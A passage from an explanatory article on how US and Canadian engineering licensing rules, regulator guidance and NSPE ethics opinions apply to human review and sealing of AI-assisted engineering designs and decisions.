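# Human review of AI decisions in professional engineering practice

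## What licensed engineers answer for and what human review adds

Human review of AI decisions in engineering is the examination of an AI system's output by a person who can accept, change or reject it. The output may be a calculation, a drawing, a specification or an instruction to running equipment. An engineering decision counts as AI-assisted if an AI system supplied the analysis behind it, the design, the recommendation or the decision itself. Regulators and legislators increasingly require such review, and in engineering their requirement sits on top of a much older one. For over a century US states have reserved certain engineering work for licensed engineers: people whom a state has authorised to practise and who answer to its licensing board. (They carry the letters P.E. in the United States and P.Eng. in Canada, where the provinces issue the licences.)

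### Why states license engineers

Wyoming began licensing engineers in 1907, before any other US state. *Squared* (2026), the statistical yearbook of the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), counts 69 licensing boards across the 50 states, the District of Columbia and four territories, including 13 that deal only with surveyors. The boards reported 1,021,124 engineering licences in 2025. A licence is valid only in the jurisdiction that issued it, so many engineers hold several. The 537,991 licences held by residents of the issuing state are therefore a better, though rough, guide to the number of licensed engineers.

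States license engineers because the public bears the risk of their work. People who drive over a bridge, for example, did not choose its designer, and few could check the calculations. The state therefore tests engineers' competence before allowing them to practise and can withdraw that permission later. NCEES's *Model Law* (2023), a template for state legislatures with no legal force of its own, gives the purpose as safeguarding the health, safety and welfare of the public, and treats practice as a privilege that the jurisdiction grants. Its standard route to a licence requires an engineering degree, two examinations and four years of experience.

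The definition of engineering practice is broad, covering designs, specifications, studies, the commissioning of systems and the checking of construction against drawings. California law also covers operations. The *Professional Engineers Act* (2025), as published by the state's licensing board, BPELSG, defines electrical engineering to include the technical control of how circuits operate. BPELSG's *Board Rules and Regulations Relating to the Practices of Professional Engineering* (2023) lists the development and control of operating and maintenance procedures among the decisions an engineer must answer for. A change to equipment that has been running for thirty years can therefore be engineering, just as a new drawing can.

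### What a seal attests

The seal is the stamp and signature by which a licensed engineer takes professional responsibility for a document. Under the NCEES model it shows the jurisdiction, the engineer's name and licence number, and the words "professional engineer". In California, civil, electrical and mechanical plans need a dated signature and seal before release for construction, and so do final calculations and reports. An interim drawing carries a label such as "not for construction" instead.

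In California, at least, the law treats an engineer's certification as a professional opinion, not a warranty, so the seal does not guarantee that the design is right. The seal also attests to how the work was produced, because an engineer may seal only what she prepared or what others prepared under her responsible charge, which the NCEES model defines as "direct control and personal supervision" of the work. An engineer who seals a design she had no part in breaks this rule even if the design is faultless. North Carolina's board keeps the same prohibition in its amended rule (NCBELS, 2024).

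States define responsible charge differently. The Alabama Administrative Code includes legal responsibility for the work. California's statute requires independent control and direction, using initiative, skill and independent judgment, and expressly excludes financial liability. Engineers and boards also disagree about whether reviewing finished work can ever count as responsible charge.

California has a practical test for the engineer who signs. Under BPELSG's rules, she must be able to answer a competent licensed colleague's questions about the project's decisions in enough detail to leave little doubt that she understood the engineering. The questions might cover design criteria, methods of analysis, the choice of materials or the economics of the alternatives. She must show that she made the decisions, or reviewed and approved them, and that she knew enough about the project to do so,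 but she does not have to defend them as if under cross-examination.

### What a licensing board can do

Under the NCEES model, anyone, including the board itself, may file a complaint against an engineer. The board or an investigative committee decides whether to bring charges, and it can subpoena witnesses and records. The engineer gets at least 30 days' notice of a hearing and may bring a lawyer and cross-examine witnesses. If a majority of the board sustains the charges, it can reprimand or fine the engineer, impose probation, or suspend or revoke the licence. California's board can suspend an engineer for up to two years.

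Licensing boards can discipline engineers on grounds that include incompetence, work outside their field, improper sealing and negligence. California defines negligence as a failure to use the care that licensed engineers in good standing ordinarily exercise in like cases. Boards can also fine unlicensed people who practise unlawfully and can ask a court for an injunction.

All these powers, such as revoking an engineer's licence, act on people and firms, so a board cannot use them against a language model. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Policy Statement 573* (2024) similarly says that AI cannot be held accountable and cannot replace the judgment of a licensed engineer. The boards' national council adopted its own position statement on the responsible use of AI a year later (NCEES, 2025). When an AI-assisted design goes wrong, a board will look for the engineer who sealed it, but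 often no engineer did.

### Engineering without a licence

Much engineering is lawful without any seal, because licensing statutes contain exemptions. According to the National Society of Professional Engineers, or NSPE, exemptions exist to varying degrees in 53 US states and territories. William Bracken, in an article for Florida's board, lists that state's:

- engineers who work under a licensed engineer in responsible charge
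- in-house engineers at manufacturers and other firms that do not provide a service directly to the public
- engineers whom public utilities employ
- engineers at defence, space and aerospace companies
- state and federal government engineers

All of these exemptions except the one for supervised engineers are commonly called "industrial exemptions". Texas has a similar set. Its statute, as reproduced in LegalFix's *Subchapter B. Exemptions*, has separate sections for employees of private corporations, employees of certain utilities and federal employees, and another for telephone companies.

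The details vary enough that the type of employer alone does not show whether an engineer is exempt. California exempts manufacturers, mining companies, utilities and other industrial corporations for work on their own products, systems or services, and it counts consultants and contract staff as employees. The exemption does not cover civil engineering or nuclear power plants, where a licensed engineer must approve the utility's engineering work. Federal engineers are exempt in California, as in Florida, but a Californian state or city department must designate a licensed engineer in responsible charge of each branch of engineering it practises.

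The NCEES model has no industrial exemption, but it does exempt a licensed engineer's subordinates under three conditions. Their work may not include final designs or decisions, and the licensed engineer must both have responsible charge of the work and verify it. The clause concerns human employees, but if a firm thinks of its AI system as a junior engineer, checking the system's work would meet only one of these conditions.

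Engineering societies disagree about whether the industrial exemptions should be kept. NSPE's *Licensure Exemptions* (2023) calls for eliminating them, arguing that exempt engineers do not have the same enforceable duties to the public. *Industrial Exemption* (2014), from the mechanical engineers' society ASME, supports the exemption for companies with proper insurance and adequate safeguards, arguing that such companies have their own stake in safe products. Some exempt employers, including the Army Corps of Engineers and the Naval Facilities Engineering Command, still require a licence for higher-level posts. But NSPE reports that the vast majority of engineers in industry and manufacturing get no encouragement to obtain one.

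The effect of a human review requirement therefore depends on where it applies. At a consulting firm that seals its drawings, it adds to an existing duty under which an identifiable person is already responsible. In an exempt factory or utility, it may be the only rule that puts such a person between the AI output and the public.

### How AI enters engineering work

Gonzales, McDonald and McMullin observe in *AI Risks Leave Construction Contracts, Coverage Misaligned* (2026) that AI is already doing substantive project work in design, engineering and construction, often before anyone has considered the liability. Language models in architects' offices draft specification sections, summarise building codes and screen contractors' submittals, according to The Legal 500's *Reasonable Control* (2026). An engineer's report is much the same kind of text. A geotechnical engineer might give a model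 a site's borehole logs and get back a draft foundation report with a recommended bearing pressure.

Software also generates designs. Mondaq's *One AI Policy, Dozens Of Professions* lists an engineer approving an AI-generated design as one example of professional use. An engineer might enter the spans and loads for a warehouse roof and receive a framing layout with every member sized.

A water company might have 10,000 lengths of pipe and enough money to inspect 500 a year. A model ranks the pipes by their estimated chance of failure, and crews inspect the top 500. The ranking therefore determines which 9,500 pipes go uninspected, even though nobody has designed anything. On a power grid, a program might adjust a transformer's voltage setting as demand rises. The new setting can take effect in seconds and leaves no document for anyone to seal, whereas the foundation report and the roof design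 are not used until somebody issues them.

### Four arrangements that people call human oversight

"Human oversight" can refer to a person acting at different stages, which affects what that person can prevent. This makes the phrase ambiguous in New Jersey bill A4731, which neither chamber has passed. The bill would define generative AI to include systems that produce outputs with "limited or no human oversight". According to Mondaq's commentary, a professional may choose the tool, write the prompt, revise the output and answer for the result, even though the system produced its first response almost alone. It is unclear whether the bill would treat oversight in that case as limited.

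In one arrangement, the AI system advises and the human decides. The water company's engineer reads the model's ranking and draws up her own inspection list, adding a low-scoring main beneath a hospital. She can reject a bad recommendation, and because the whole question is still open when it reaches her, she can also add what the model left out. This protection weakens if she adopts the model's ranking every year without reading it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output with less scrutiny than the evidence warrants, makes this more likely.

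Prior approval is human review that must end in acceptance before the decision takes effect. The roof design stays in a queue, and nobody builds it until the engineer approves it. She can keep any error she finds from reaching the site, but she is much less likely to notice a better layout that the program never produced. Under California's rule, which seems to support this arrangement, the engineer in responsible charge "makes or reviews and approves" engineering decisions before their implementation. But BPELSG's rules count choosing which alternatives to investigate and choosing design standards and methods among those decisions. Approving a finished layout does not obviously cover either.

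Many organisations will find it cheaper to review a sample afterwards. Suppose an engineer reads a random tenth of the AI-drafted inspection reports a month after they go out. She is too late to keep errors out of those reports, although she may be able to correct them before anyone comes to harm, and there is a 90 per cent chance that she never reads a given report that contains an error. Sampling is better at catching faults that repeat. If 2 per cent of reports contain the same mistake, and she would recognise it on sight, a sample of 100 has an 87 per cent chance of including at least one example (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). She can then remove the cause before it affects later reports.

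Finally, a person may monitor the system as it runs and intervene when something looks wrong. An operator watching the grid program can prevent harm only if it develops slowly enough for her to notice it, decide what to do and act. She has time to respond to a transformer that overheats over an hour, but not to a breaker that opens in a tenth of a second. She may also miss a bad setting that has no visible effect until the next storm.

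One organisation can run several of these arrangements at once, which makes its statistics easy to misread. The review rate is the share of AI-assisted decisions that received a stated kind of human review. It does not measure whether the reviewers would have caught a mistake. Suppose the grid program makes 1,000 changes in a month. An operator monitors them all, an engineer samples 50 afterwards, and the 10 largest need prior approval. The utility could report a review rate of 100 per cent, 5 per cent or 1 per cent, depending on which kind of review it counted.

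### Whether review is enough for responsibility

Suppose the engineer with the warehouse roof checks the members in the finished layout, finds nothing wrong and approves the design before construction starts. She has met any ordinary requirement for human review, but it is less clear whether she may seal the drawings. NSPE describes the engineer in responsible charge as actively engaged "from conception to completion", but she did not choose which layouts to compare and may not have chosen the method of analysis. She has a stronger case under California's wording, provided that she also reviewed those earlier choices and could answer a colleague's questions about them. Even if her design is sound, it is unclear whether reviewing a decision is enough for an engineer to properly take responsibility for it.

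## Finding the professional rules that apply

Whether the warehouse engineer may seal her roof drawings depends first on where the warehouse is. An engineer licensed in both Texas and North Carolina can have different duties for identical roofs in the two states. She also has to work out which documents contain rules she could lose her licence for breaking. Licensing bodies and engineering societies have published a good deal about AI since 2024, and some of them tell engineers what they "must" do but have no power to enforce it.

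### What binds an engineer and what advises her

It helps to search in order of legal force:

1. The licensing statute, which a legislature passes. It sets out who needs a licence and how an engineer can lose one.
2. The board's rules, called bylaws in British Columbia. The board adopts them under powers in the statute, and they bind every licensee.
3. The board's guidelines, advisories, practice notices and opinion letters. Here the board explains how it reads the statute and the rules, often with advice of its own mixed in.
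4. Position statements from NCEES, which has no authority over individual engineers.
5. Policies of engineering societies, which cannot take away a licence.

A board's rules can cover AI without mentioning it, though a web search for AI guidance will probably turn up guidelines and position statements first. For example, the Florida Administrative Code's *Use of Computer Software and Hardware* (1993) makes engineers responsible for the results of any software or hardware they use in providing engineering services. That includes AI systems, but the rule does not require engineers to review anything.

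North Carolina's rule on responsible charge goes further, because it regulates how an engineer works. Eben writes in *Law*, an article for a construction news site, that the state's conduct rules bind every licensed individual and firm, and that the board broadened this rule from 1 May 2024. Before then, a licensee could exercise responsible charge only over an employee. Anyone working from an old copy would apply the wrong test, so the date of the text is worth checking.

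### How much force a guideline has

Guidelines are harder to classify, because boards use them both to restate binding duties and to add new advice, and the choice of "should" or "shall" doesn't reliably distinguish the two. Under *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), by the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, an engineer "should" review both the work in progress and the final product. This duty is binding because the board is quoting its own rule on responsible charge. The engineer also "shall" be able to reproduce the output without any AI program, but the board quotes no rule for that condition, so it is easier to dispute despite the stronger verb.

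British Columbia's regulator separates guidance from binding rules more carefully. Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Professional Practice* (2024) is an advisory, but it cites bylaws that already require a written risk assessment for all professional work and require a second engineer to independently review high-risk work. Those duties would bind engineers in the province even without the advisory.

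British Columbia's rules do not automatically bind an engineer in Ontario. PEO, Ontario's regulator, adopted the same advisory as a guideline, but tells engineers in a note to refer to Ontario's statutes, regulations and code of ethics instead of British Columbia's. An Ontario engineer who reads that a second engineer must review her high-risk work therefore has to check whether any Ontario rule requires it.

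In their AI guidance, the Texas and Alberta regulators add very little to their existing rules. Many licensees had asked the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors how AI fits the rules, and the board answered in its *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) that AI is a tool they may use with oversight and review. The letter's legal status is odd because it begins as an approved policy advisory opinion but ends with the board declining to develop a new one, since it considers the existing statute and rules adequate. An engineer who wants to rely on the letter should cite the rules it lists, such as 137.33(b) and 137.55(b), which the board gives as the basis for reviewing outputs. Alberta's regulator, APEGA, likewise refers engineers to its practice standard on authenticating professional work products in its *Guidance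 for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025).

Newfoundland and Labrador's regulator, PEGNL, makes the strongest claim for its own guidance. In its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work*, which its board approved in May 2026, PEGNL warns that not following its guidelines could lead to discipline. It describes guidelines in general as advice on what people normally expect of a reasonable and prudent engineer. Such advice can probably have this effect because an engineer who ignored it would have to persuade a disciplinary panel that she was prudent anyway. The guideline also applies to firms with a permit to practise, which must have internal policies on approved tools, quality assurance for AI outputs and regular audits of their AI systems.

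### National statements and society policies

In 2025, NCEES adopted Position Statement 6.10 on the responsible use of AI, which says that licensed professionals "must critically assess AI outputs" and perform independent checks before implementation. Idaho has not adopted the statement into law or rule, although its board circulated it to licensees, according to the covering letter in the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026). The board did so because it had noticed more plans and technical analyses coming from AI tools nationally, and it expects that more guidance or regulation may follow.

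In the statement, NCEES also urges the boards to develop specific guidelines or rules on AI. Delegates from 67 of the 69 member boards attended its 2025 annual meeting, where the workshops for engineers and surveyors covered AI (NCEES, 2025). But each state has to change its own rules, and Idaho had not done so by January 2026.

Professional societies' policies have less legal force. ASCE's Policy Statement 573 keeps the civil engineer responsible for planning, design, building, operations and maintenance, but it contains no review procedure. Some engineers hold specialty certifications as well as licences. Missouri S&T's *Engineering certification board adopts AI and ethics policies* (2026) reports that the Council of Engineering and Scientific Specialty Boards adopted an AI policy in March 2026 that stresses transparency, accountability and verifiability. The council deals with certification,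 so its policy cannot change what a state requires of a licensee.

### What the regulators ask for

The table compares the seven texts on what an engineer must review, who does it, when, and what proof she needs.

| Text | Legal force | What to review, and who reviews it | When | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCEES Position Statement 6.10, as sent out by Idaho's board | None of its own | AI outputs, by the licensee, with independent checks | Before implementation | Documented methods, data sources and assumptions |
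| North Carolina's board | Guideline that restates a binding rule | Data inputs, work in progress and final product, by the licensee in responsible charge | Throughout the work | Calculations, drawings, inputs, outputs and validation procedures |
| Texas board | Opinion letter that relies on existing rules | Outputs, by the licensee, for completeness, accuracy and accepted principles | No time stated, but linked to sealing | None stated |
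| Engineers and Geoscientists BC | Advisory that cites binding bylaws; a guideline in Ontario | Work that uses AI, by the responsible professional, and high-risk work by a second one too | In all phases of the work | Risk assessment, documented checks and project records |
| APEGA | Practice notice that cites a practice standard | AI results in a work product, by the licensed professional | When authenticating the product | Evidence of due diligence, plus authentication |
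| PEGNL | Guideline; breach could lead to discipline | AI outputs, by the professional member, with independent verification | Before relying on them | Auditable records, plus disclosure where AI materially affects the work |
| ASCE | Society policy | No procedure; the engineer keeps responsibility | Not stated | None stated |

All seven leave the engineer responsible for the work, but they differ most on when she has to get involved. As the Texas letter is worded, the warehouse engineer could wait and review the finished layout, although the state's other rules on sealing would still apply. In North Carolina, she would have difficulty complying if she first saw the design after the program had finished, because she is expected to examine and direct the work as it develops. British Columbia takes a similar view of delegated work. If a junior engineer produced the layout with an AI tool, the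 engineer who takes responsibility must have been actively involved in the junior's work and must apply the same standard of care as if she had used the tool herself.

Regulators also use the word "independent" to mean different things. In British Columbia, independent review means that a separate professional examines the work. In Newfoundland and Labrador, the engineer herself must independently verify AI outputs "using traditional methods or professional judgment". A hand calculation of the roof's longest beam would clearly qualify. It is less clear whether reading the program's calculation and finding it reasonable would count as professional judgment. The NCEES statement does not define its independent checks. A firm that writes "independently checked" on a drawing should therefore record who checked it and how.

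Regulators also disagree about whether AI differs from other engineering software. Alberta's regulator, APEGA, tells engineers to treat AI results no differently from those of software, calculators or lookup tables, and the Texas board compares AI with "any other software tool". British Columbia's regulator says AI carries risks that traditional software does not and will probably need extra safeguards. Engineers are responsible for their work whatever tool they use, so APEGA's comparison is sound on responsibility, but it is less convincing on checking. An engineer can test a beam-design program on a textbook problem and reasonably expect it to treat the next beam the same way, whereas some AI systems give different answers to the same question. For systems that keep learning in use, British Columbia's advisory suggests that engineers may have to validate the output every time.

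British Columbia and Newfoundland and Labrador differ on AI systems that nobody can fully explain. In British Columbia, engineers should not rely on AI output for projects with safety or environmental risks unless they understand the processes and reasoning behind it. Read strictly, this would rule out using large language models for most structural work. PEGNL, the regulator in Newfoundland and Labrador, accepts that engineers often cannot inspect how such tools work and asks for more human review in those cases. This is more practical, but it depends heavily on the review being good enough to make up for what the engineer cannot see.

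Almost everywhere, engineers who use AI are required to be competent, which can mean knowing the engineering or knowing the tool. The Texas and North Carolina boards are mainly concerned with the engineering: a structural engineer should not use AI to take on a geotechnical project that she could not handle without it. APEGA stresses knowledge of the tool and says that an engineer who cannot competently judge its risks and limitations should not use it. PEGNL expects engineers to review a tool's documentation and validation before first using it. An engineer choosing a reviewer should look for someone competent in both areas, since a geotechnical expert may not know that the model invents references, and a software specialist may not notice an implausible bearing pressure.

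The advice also varies in whom it covers. British Columbia's advisory covers engineers who use AI systems built by others, but not those who build them, while APEGA covers both. If a licensed engineer at an Albertan water company developed the model that ranks its pipes, she would have to authenticate and validate the model as well as any report that used its rankings. None of these bodies addresses its guidance to unlicensed engineers in exempt factories, who may have to look to their employers or to other legislation for a review requirement.

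No single province's text is strictest on every point, so a firm that works in several provinces cannot rely on one text everywhere. A firm that met every requirement in Newfoundland and Labrador could still lack the second engineer's review that British Columbia requires for high-risk work. One that followed British Columbia's advisory could fail to tell a client in Newfoundland and Labrador about its use of AI, because British Columbia does not explicitly require disclosure. The firm would need to combine the requirements or keep a short list of them for each place where it seals work.

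### How much of the output an engineer must review

None of the seven texts sets a numerical review rate. Taken literally, most imply that engineers must review every AI output they rely on. PEGNL, for instance, requires members to verify AI-generated "designs, calculations, reports" and makes no allowance for sampling. That requirement is reasonable for a foundation report, which an engineer can read in an afternoon, but much harder to apply to a model that scores 10,000 pipes.

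Engineers and Geoscientists BC comes closest to addressing the problem. It asks engineers to consider whether they are using AI as an aid whose output they can check further, or for decisions they cannot fully verify beforehand, such as scoring a large data set. But it treats this as a risk to assess and does not state how many of the scores an engineer should check. The water company could not cite any of these texts to show that checking 5 per cent of its pipes is enough, and a regulator who thought 5 per cent too low would have no published figure to cite either.

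### Whether binding rules on AI are coming

Florida, Idaho, North Carolina and Texas appear to have no binding rule that regulates AI by name. Florida's board revises its rules regularly, but the latest changes in FBPE's *Recent updates to Florida engineering rules* (2026) concern experience, education and the inspectors of certain large buildings. NCEES has 69 member boards, so an engineer elsewhere should check her own board's rules before assuming that they don't address AI.

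Regulators are divided on whether they need new rules. The Texas board thought in 2024 that its existing ones were adequate. Zana Raybon, the executive director of Florida's board, has written that AI and other changes are altering engineering in ways that the state's framework "wasn't built to handle", and asks whether an engineer can truly review and approve something that an algorithm produced. Monica Gilmore, her counterpart in Mississippi, accepts in NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026) that engineers answer for whatever they seal, but asks whether that accountability is enough to protect the public. Both articles are personal commentary and are not binding. The older rules settle well enough who is responsible, which supports the Texas position. They are weaker on Raybon's question, because making an engineer responsible for software results does not establish what counts as reviewing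 them.

NCEES's *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026) lists 96 motions for the council's August 2026 annual meeting, and none has AI or Position Statement 6.10 in its title. Delegates could propose additions until the morning of 20 August, and the minutes would list any added later. The council's law enforcement committee also planned a June webinar on AI in engineering, including how board investigators can use it.

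Two proposals in NCEES's *Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) could affect AI-assisted work. The licensure committee proposes that the model law define a seal as a statement that the professional is in "responsible control" of the document. A task force on structural practice wants to add the condition assessment of structures to the definition of engineering because, it argues, the work demands a high degree of engineering judgment and puts the public at serious risk if done badly. In a state that adopted this broader definition, a firm that used AI to assess an ageing bridge from photographs would find it harder to argue that the task was mere inspection and needed no licensed engineer.

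Neither change would come soon, because both motions only instruct another committee to incorporate the wording into the model law. When delegates gave that committee similar instructions in 2025, it brought the amendments to a vote in 2026. On that timetable, the new definitions would come to a vote in 2027, and each state would then decide whether to adopt them.

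## Deciding whether the engineer may review or must decide

The warehouse engineer first saw her roof design after the program had finished it, so it is unclear whether she was ever in responsible charge of it.

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review, which publishes opinions on invented or simplified facts, has given the most detailed answer so far in Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. The case was one of five new ones that the newsletter FL PE Matters (2025) announced in September 2025. The opinion is advisory, according to The Legal 500.

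### A checked report and a skimmed design

Client W hired Engineer A, an experienced environmental engineer, for two jobs at one site. One was to analyze groundwater data and write a report on an organic compound of growing concern as a contaminant. The other was to prepare plans and specifications for modifying the site's groundwater infrastructure. Engineer A was technically strong but less confident as a writer, and the mentor who used to review her drafts had retired. She used AI for both jobs.

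For the report, she entered the client's information into open-source AI software, refined her prompts a few times and received a draft. She reviewed it thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles, searching phrases online to make sure they did not copy existing text, and rewording some passages. She sent the client the report, marked as a draft but with her seal on it.

The plans came from an AI drafting tool that was new to the market and that she had never used. She gave its output a cursory review and adjusted some elements to suit the site. The client found misaligned dimensions and, more seriously, missing safety features that local regulations required, and told her to revise the plans. The client was satisfied with the report, apart from some grammar, but remarked that it read as if two people had written it.

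The board reached three conclusions:

1. Using AI for the report was partly ethical. Engineer A was competent and had checked the text properly, but she had uploaded the client's private information without permission and had left out technical citations.
2. Using AI for the plans was not wrong in itself. She acted unethically by failing to maintain responsible charge over the tool and its output before she sealed the plans and handed them over.
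3. She had no duty to tell the client about the AI unless her contract required it, though engineers should consider doing so when AI plays a significant role.

The last conclusion is hard to reconcile with the board's discussion, which found that AI had shaped both documents enough to warrant disclosure under the duty to give credit, so a cautious engineer would disclose the use of AI.

The different results for the report and the plans also need explaining. For both, Engineer A gave a program the client's information and got back a draft. The board found that the report stayed under her direction and control because of the work she did on it afterwards. But for the plans, it relied on NSPE's definition of responsible charge, which excludes "reviewing drawings or documents after preparation without involvement in the design and development process". Read literally, that exclusion would seem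 to cover her work on the report as well.

The client's comments suggest one way to reconcile the two. The report's introduction, on how people make and use the compound, was polished. The analysis of the monitoring data was rougher, so Engineer A may have written it herself, about a site she had observed for over a year. If so, AI wrote the background and she did the engineering. In the plans, the tool produced the layouts and technical specifications, which are engineering decisions. The board did not draw this distinction, but it explains the outcome better than the depth of her review does.

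The opinion leaves unclear how the board would have ruled if Engineer A had checked the plans as carefully as she checked the report. The board criticised her for lacking "a comprehensive verification process", so a thorough check might have satisfied it. But it also wrote that an engineer using AI must outline guidelines and constraints for the solution, as she would for an intern, and checking the plans afterwards does not meet that requirement.

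NSPE adopted its definition of responsible charge in January 2017 and revised it in 2019. The definition had a sunset date of September 2022, but the ethics board still applied it to AI. It requires engineering decisions to come from the engineer personally or from "others" whom she has the authority to direct. Those "others" were presumably meant to be people, but the board's finding about responsible charge "over the AI tool" implies that they can include software, provided that somebody actually directs it.

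### Where California and North Carolina differ

California's rule on responsible charge is a better authority for an engineer who wants to rely on review. It dates from 1977, and the board last amended it in 2005, so it wasn't written with AI-generated designs in mind. Under the rule, she can review and approve decisions remotely, as long as she does so before they are implemented. She must also determine whether design criteria and technical recommendations from others apply to the project before she incorporates them. If an AI system proposes a bearing pressure, she has to decide whether that figure suits the ground at the site. Checking that the later arithmetic follows from it isn't enough.

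Whether an engineer's review comes in time depends on what "implementation" means, which the rule does not define. Suppose an AI system compares three types of foundation and develops the cheapest. California's list of engineering decisions includes choosing which alternatives to compare. If implementation means construction, the engineer can still review that choice the next morning. If it means acting on the decision, the system implemented the choice when it began analysing those three types, and her approval comes too late. The construction reading seems more natural, since the rule concerns decisions that could create a hazard, and a design endangers nobody until it is built.

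California's provision for a "successor licensee" also shows that responsible charge can extend to decisions that the engineer did not originate. When an engineer cannot finish a project, or somebody adapts an earlier design to a new site, BPELSG lets another engineer take responsible charge of the work. The successor must exercise the same control and be able to answer the same questions as if she had begun it. The original engineer generally remains answerable for her own part, but an AI design has no original engineer.

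North Carolina's test is harder to meet by reviewing at the end, because it also covers work in progress. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors' *Rules of Professional Conduct* (2023) requires an engineer who delegates tasks to "have and exercise" the authority to change or reject that work. She must know the work's scope, limitations and special requirements, and she bears the burden of proving all this with records. The same conditions apply if she takes over from an unavailable colleague or adopts a plan that an out-of-state engineer has sealed.

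The board's 2024 amendment, which extended responsible charge beyond employees, makes it easier to fit AI into this scheme. An AI system is not an employee, so the old wording offered no obvious way to supervise one. In *Board Amends Rule Expanding Scope of Responsible Charge* (Tripp, 2024), the board's lawyer explains that the change covers subcontractors and other non-employees. The article does not mention software, but the board's 2025 AI guidelines assume that an engineer can be in responsible charge of work in which AI produces the final product. The amendment did not relax the supervision requirement. Tripp stresses that licensees' responsibilities have increased, and that hiring people without supervising them adequately no longer satisfies the rule.

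Oregon's rule falls somewhere between the two. It calls for the engineer to substantially perform a list of activities, including establishing the method of work, setting quality controls, communicating with clients, reviewing designs and correcting errors. An engineer who only reviewed designs and corrected errors would have done some but not all of these, and she would have to guess how many "substantially" requires.

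### Software, junior engineer or outside designer

Much of the disagreement comes from engineers seeing AI in different ways. An engineer who sees it as software will want to check its results, one who sees it as a junior colleague will want to direct it, and one who sees it as a stranger may refuse to seal its work.

An engineer who runs a structural analysis on a computer checks that the model and results make sense, then seals the drawings without re-solving the thousands of simultaneous equations by hand. Kassabian and Lim (2024), an engineer and a lawyer, point out that this still counts as engineering because she makes the decisions. The same reasoning could apply to AI as another kind of software. A footing is no weaker because a program proposed its dimensions, and if a competent check would find every serious error, requiring the engineer to take part in the earlier stages adds cost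 but does not improve safety.

NSPE's ethics board moved some way towards this view in 1990. In Case 86-2, it had condemned a chief engineer for sealing his staff's plans without checking them in detail. It had read "direction and control" so literally that he would have had to do every task himself, and many engineers objected that hardly anyone practised that way. The 1990 decision, Case 90-6 (*Use Of Cadd System*), concerned drawings made with computer-aided drafting and design. The board decided that an engineer could ethically seal plans that others had prepared if she had checked and reviewed them "in some detail".

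The board conceded less in Case 90-6 than it may seem. The chief engineer in Case 86-2 had helped to set the concept and design requirements and had answered technical questions as the designs progressed, but he had not reviewed the designs in detail. Case 90-6 therefore supports adding detailed review to an engineer's direction of the work, but it is weak authority for replacing direction with review. The board also warned engineers against adopting a computer's solution that they had neither prepared nor fully understood just because the system had worked well for them before.

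Kassabian and Lim acknowledge another limit to the comparison with software. Analysis programs calculate the consequences of an engineer's choices, whereas AI increasingly makes the choices or offers the options, and not always explicitly. Checking the results of the structural analysis was enough because the engineer had already chosen the structure.

Software can't supply the competence that checking requires. In NSPE's Case 98-3, *Use Of CD-ROM For Highway Design*, a chemical engineer with no experience of designing facilities bought a CD-ROM whose sellers promised that a novice could design a highway by clicking on the "Highways" window. He began offering design and construction services. The board found this unethical, and its finding didn't depend on a fault in any drawing. AI tools are far more capable than that CD-ROM, but an engineer who doesn't understand highways is no better able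 to judge their output.

The best argument for directing AI from the start, as one would a junior engineer, is that the decisions that most need a licensed engineer come early. On soft ground, the choice between piles and shallow footings matters far more than the spacing of the reinforcement. A reviewer who receives a finished design for shallow footings will probably check the footings without questioning that choice. If she had considered the ground first, she might have asked for piles.

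The profession also has long experience of this arrangement. Unlicensed graduates do a great deal of engineering while a licensed engineer sets the task, follows the work and verifies it. The board made this comparison in Case 24-2, saying that an engineer should consider and challenge recommendations from a program or an intern, and should understand the results before accepting them. In *Signing and Sealing Documents*, an NSPE case about sprinkler systems, the board described a division of labour that would suit AI well, in which the engineer prepares the design and the contractor's technicians then lay out the system and prepare shop drawings that follow it.

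AI differs from a graduate engineer in ways that give reason to supervise it more closely. Kassabian and Lim recommend checking its work much as one would check a person's, for bias, blind spots and illogical leaps, but they add that it gives none of the verbal and non-verbal cues that help a reviewer question a colleague. A graduate who is out of her depth, for example, often looks unsure. Supervisors also learn over the years what each graduate can do, whereas a software update can make what they know about an AI system obsolete in a day. Speed is the more practical difficulty, because a system that finishes in an hour leaves little development to supervise unless the engineer makes it stop partway for review.

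**AI as an outside designer.** An undated NSPE opinion shows why some engineers would refuse to seal an AI design however well they had checked it. A public agency's staff decided how to repair each segment of its underground utility lines, and a consulting firm drew the plans to their instructions. After a qualified engineer at the firm reviewed the drawings, the agency asked him to seal them. NSPE's board held that sealing them would be unethical because he had made none of the engineering decisions and could not verify the repair methods without data on the condition of the lines, which the agency had never given him.

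The reasoning applies quite well to AI. A finished design shows what the designer chose, but often not the options the designer rejected or never considered. A reviewer can confirm that every member is strong enough and still not know whether a test that was never done would have changed the design. She could ask a human designer about this. An AI system will also explain its design if asked, but she cannot be sure that the explanation describes how the system reached it.

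Several states, however, let an engineer make another professional's work her own by reviewing it. In Alabama, a seal can mean that the engineer has reviewed a document in enough depth to assume responsibility for it, according to the rule as reproduced by the law firm Baker Donelson. Utah's statute, as published by CounselStack, has a similar provision that calls for "a thorough review" of work that someone else prepared in part. In Case 20-6, *Equipment Design Certification*, NSPE's own ethics board acknowledged that some state boards accept the sealing of documents that an engineer has "critically examined and evaluated". So reviewing finished work can sometimes be enough, despite what NSPE's definition implies.

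But the Alabama and Utah provisions apply to the work of another *licensed* professional, and an AI system has no licence. This also means that if the reviewer of an AI design cannot seal it, nobody can, whereas the agency's own engineers could have sealed the utility plans. An engineer who accepts the outside-designer view therefore has to do the design herself and use the AI version only for comparison.

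None of these comparisons fits every use of AI, and each may fit the same system at different times in a single week. It is more useful to ask who made the engineering decisions. If the engineer chose the alternatives, the criteria and the method, and AI worked out the consequences, she can reasonably finish the job by checking the results. If AI made some of those choices within limits she set, she needs to have followed them as AI made them. If AI made all of them, the design is effectively a stranger's, even if she checks it and finds no errors.

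### Reproducing the output without AI

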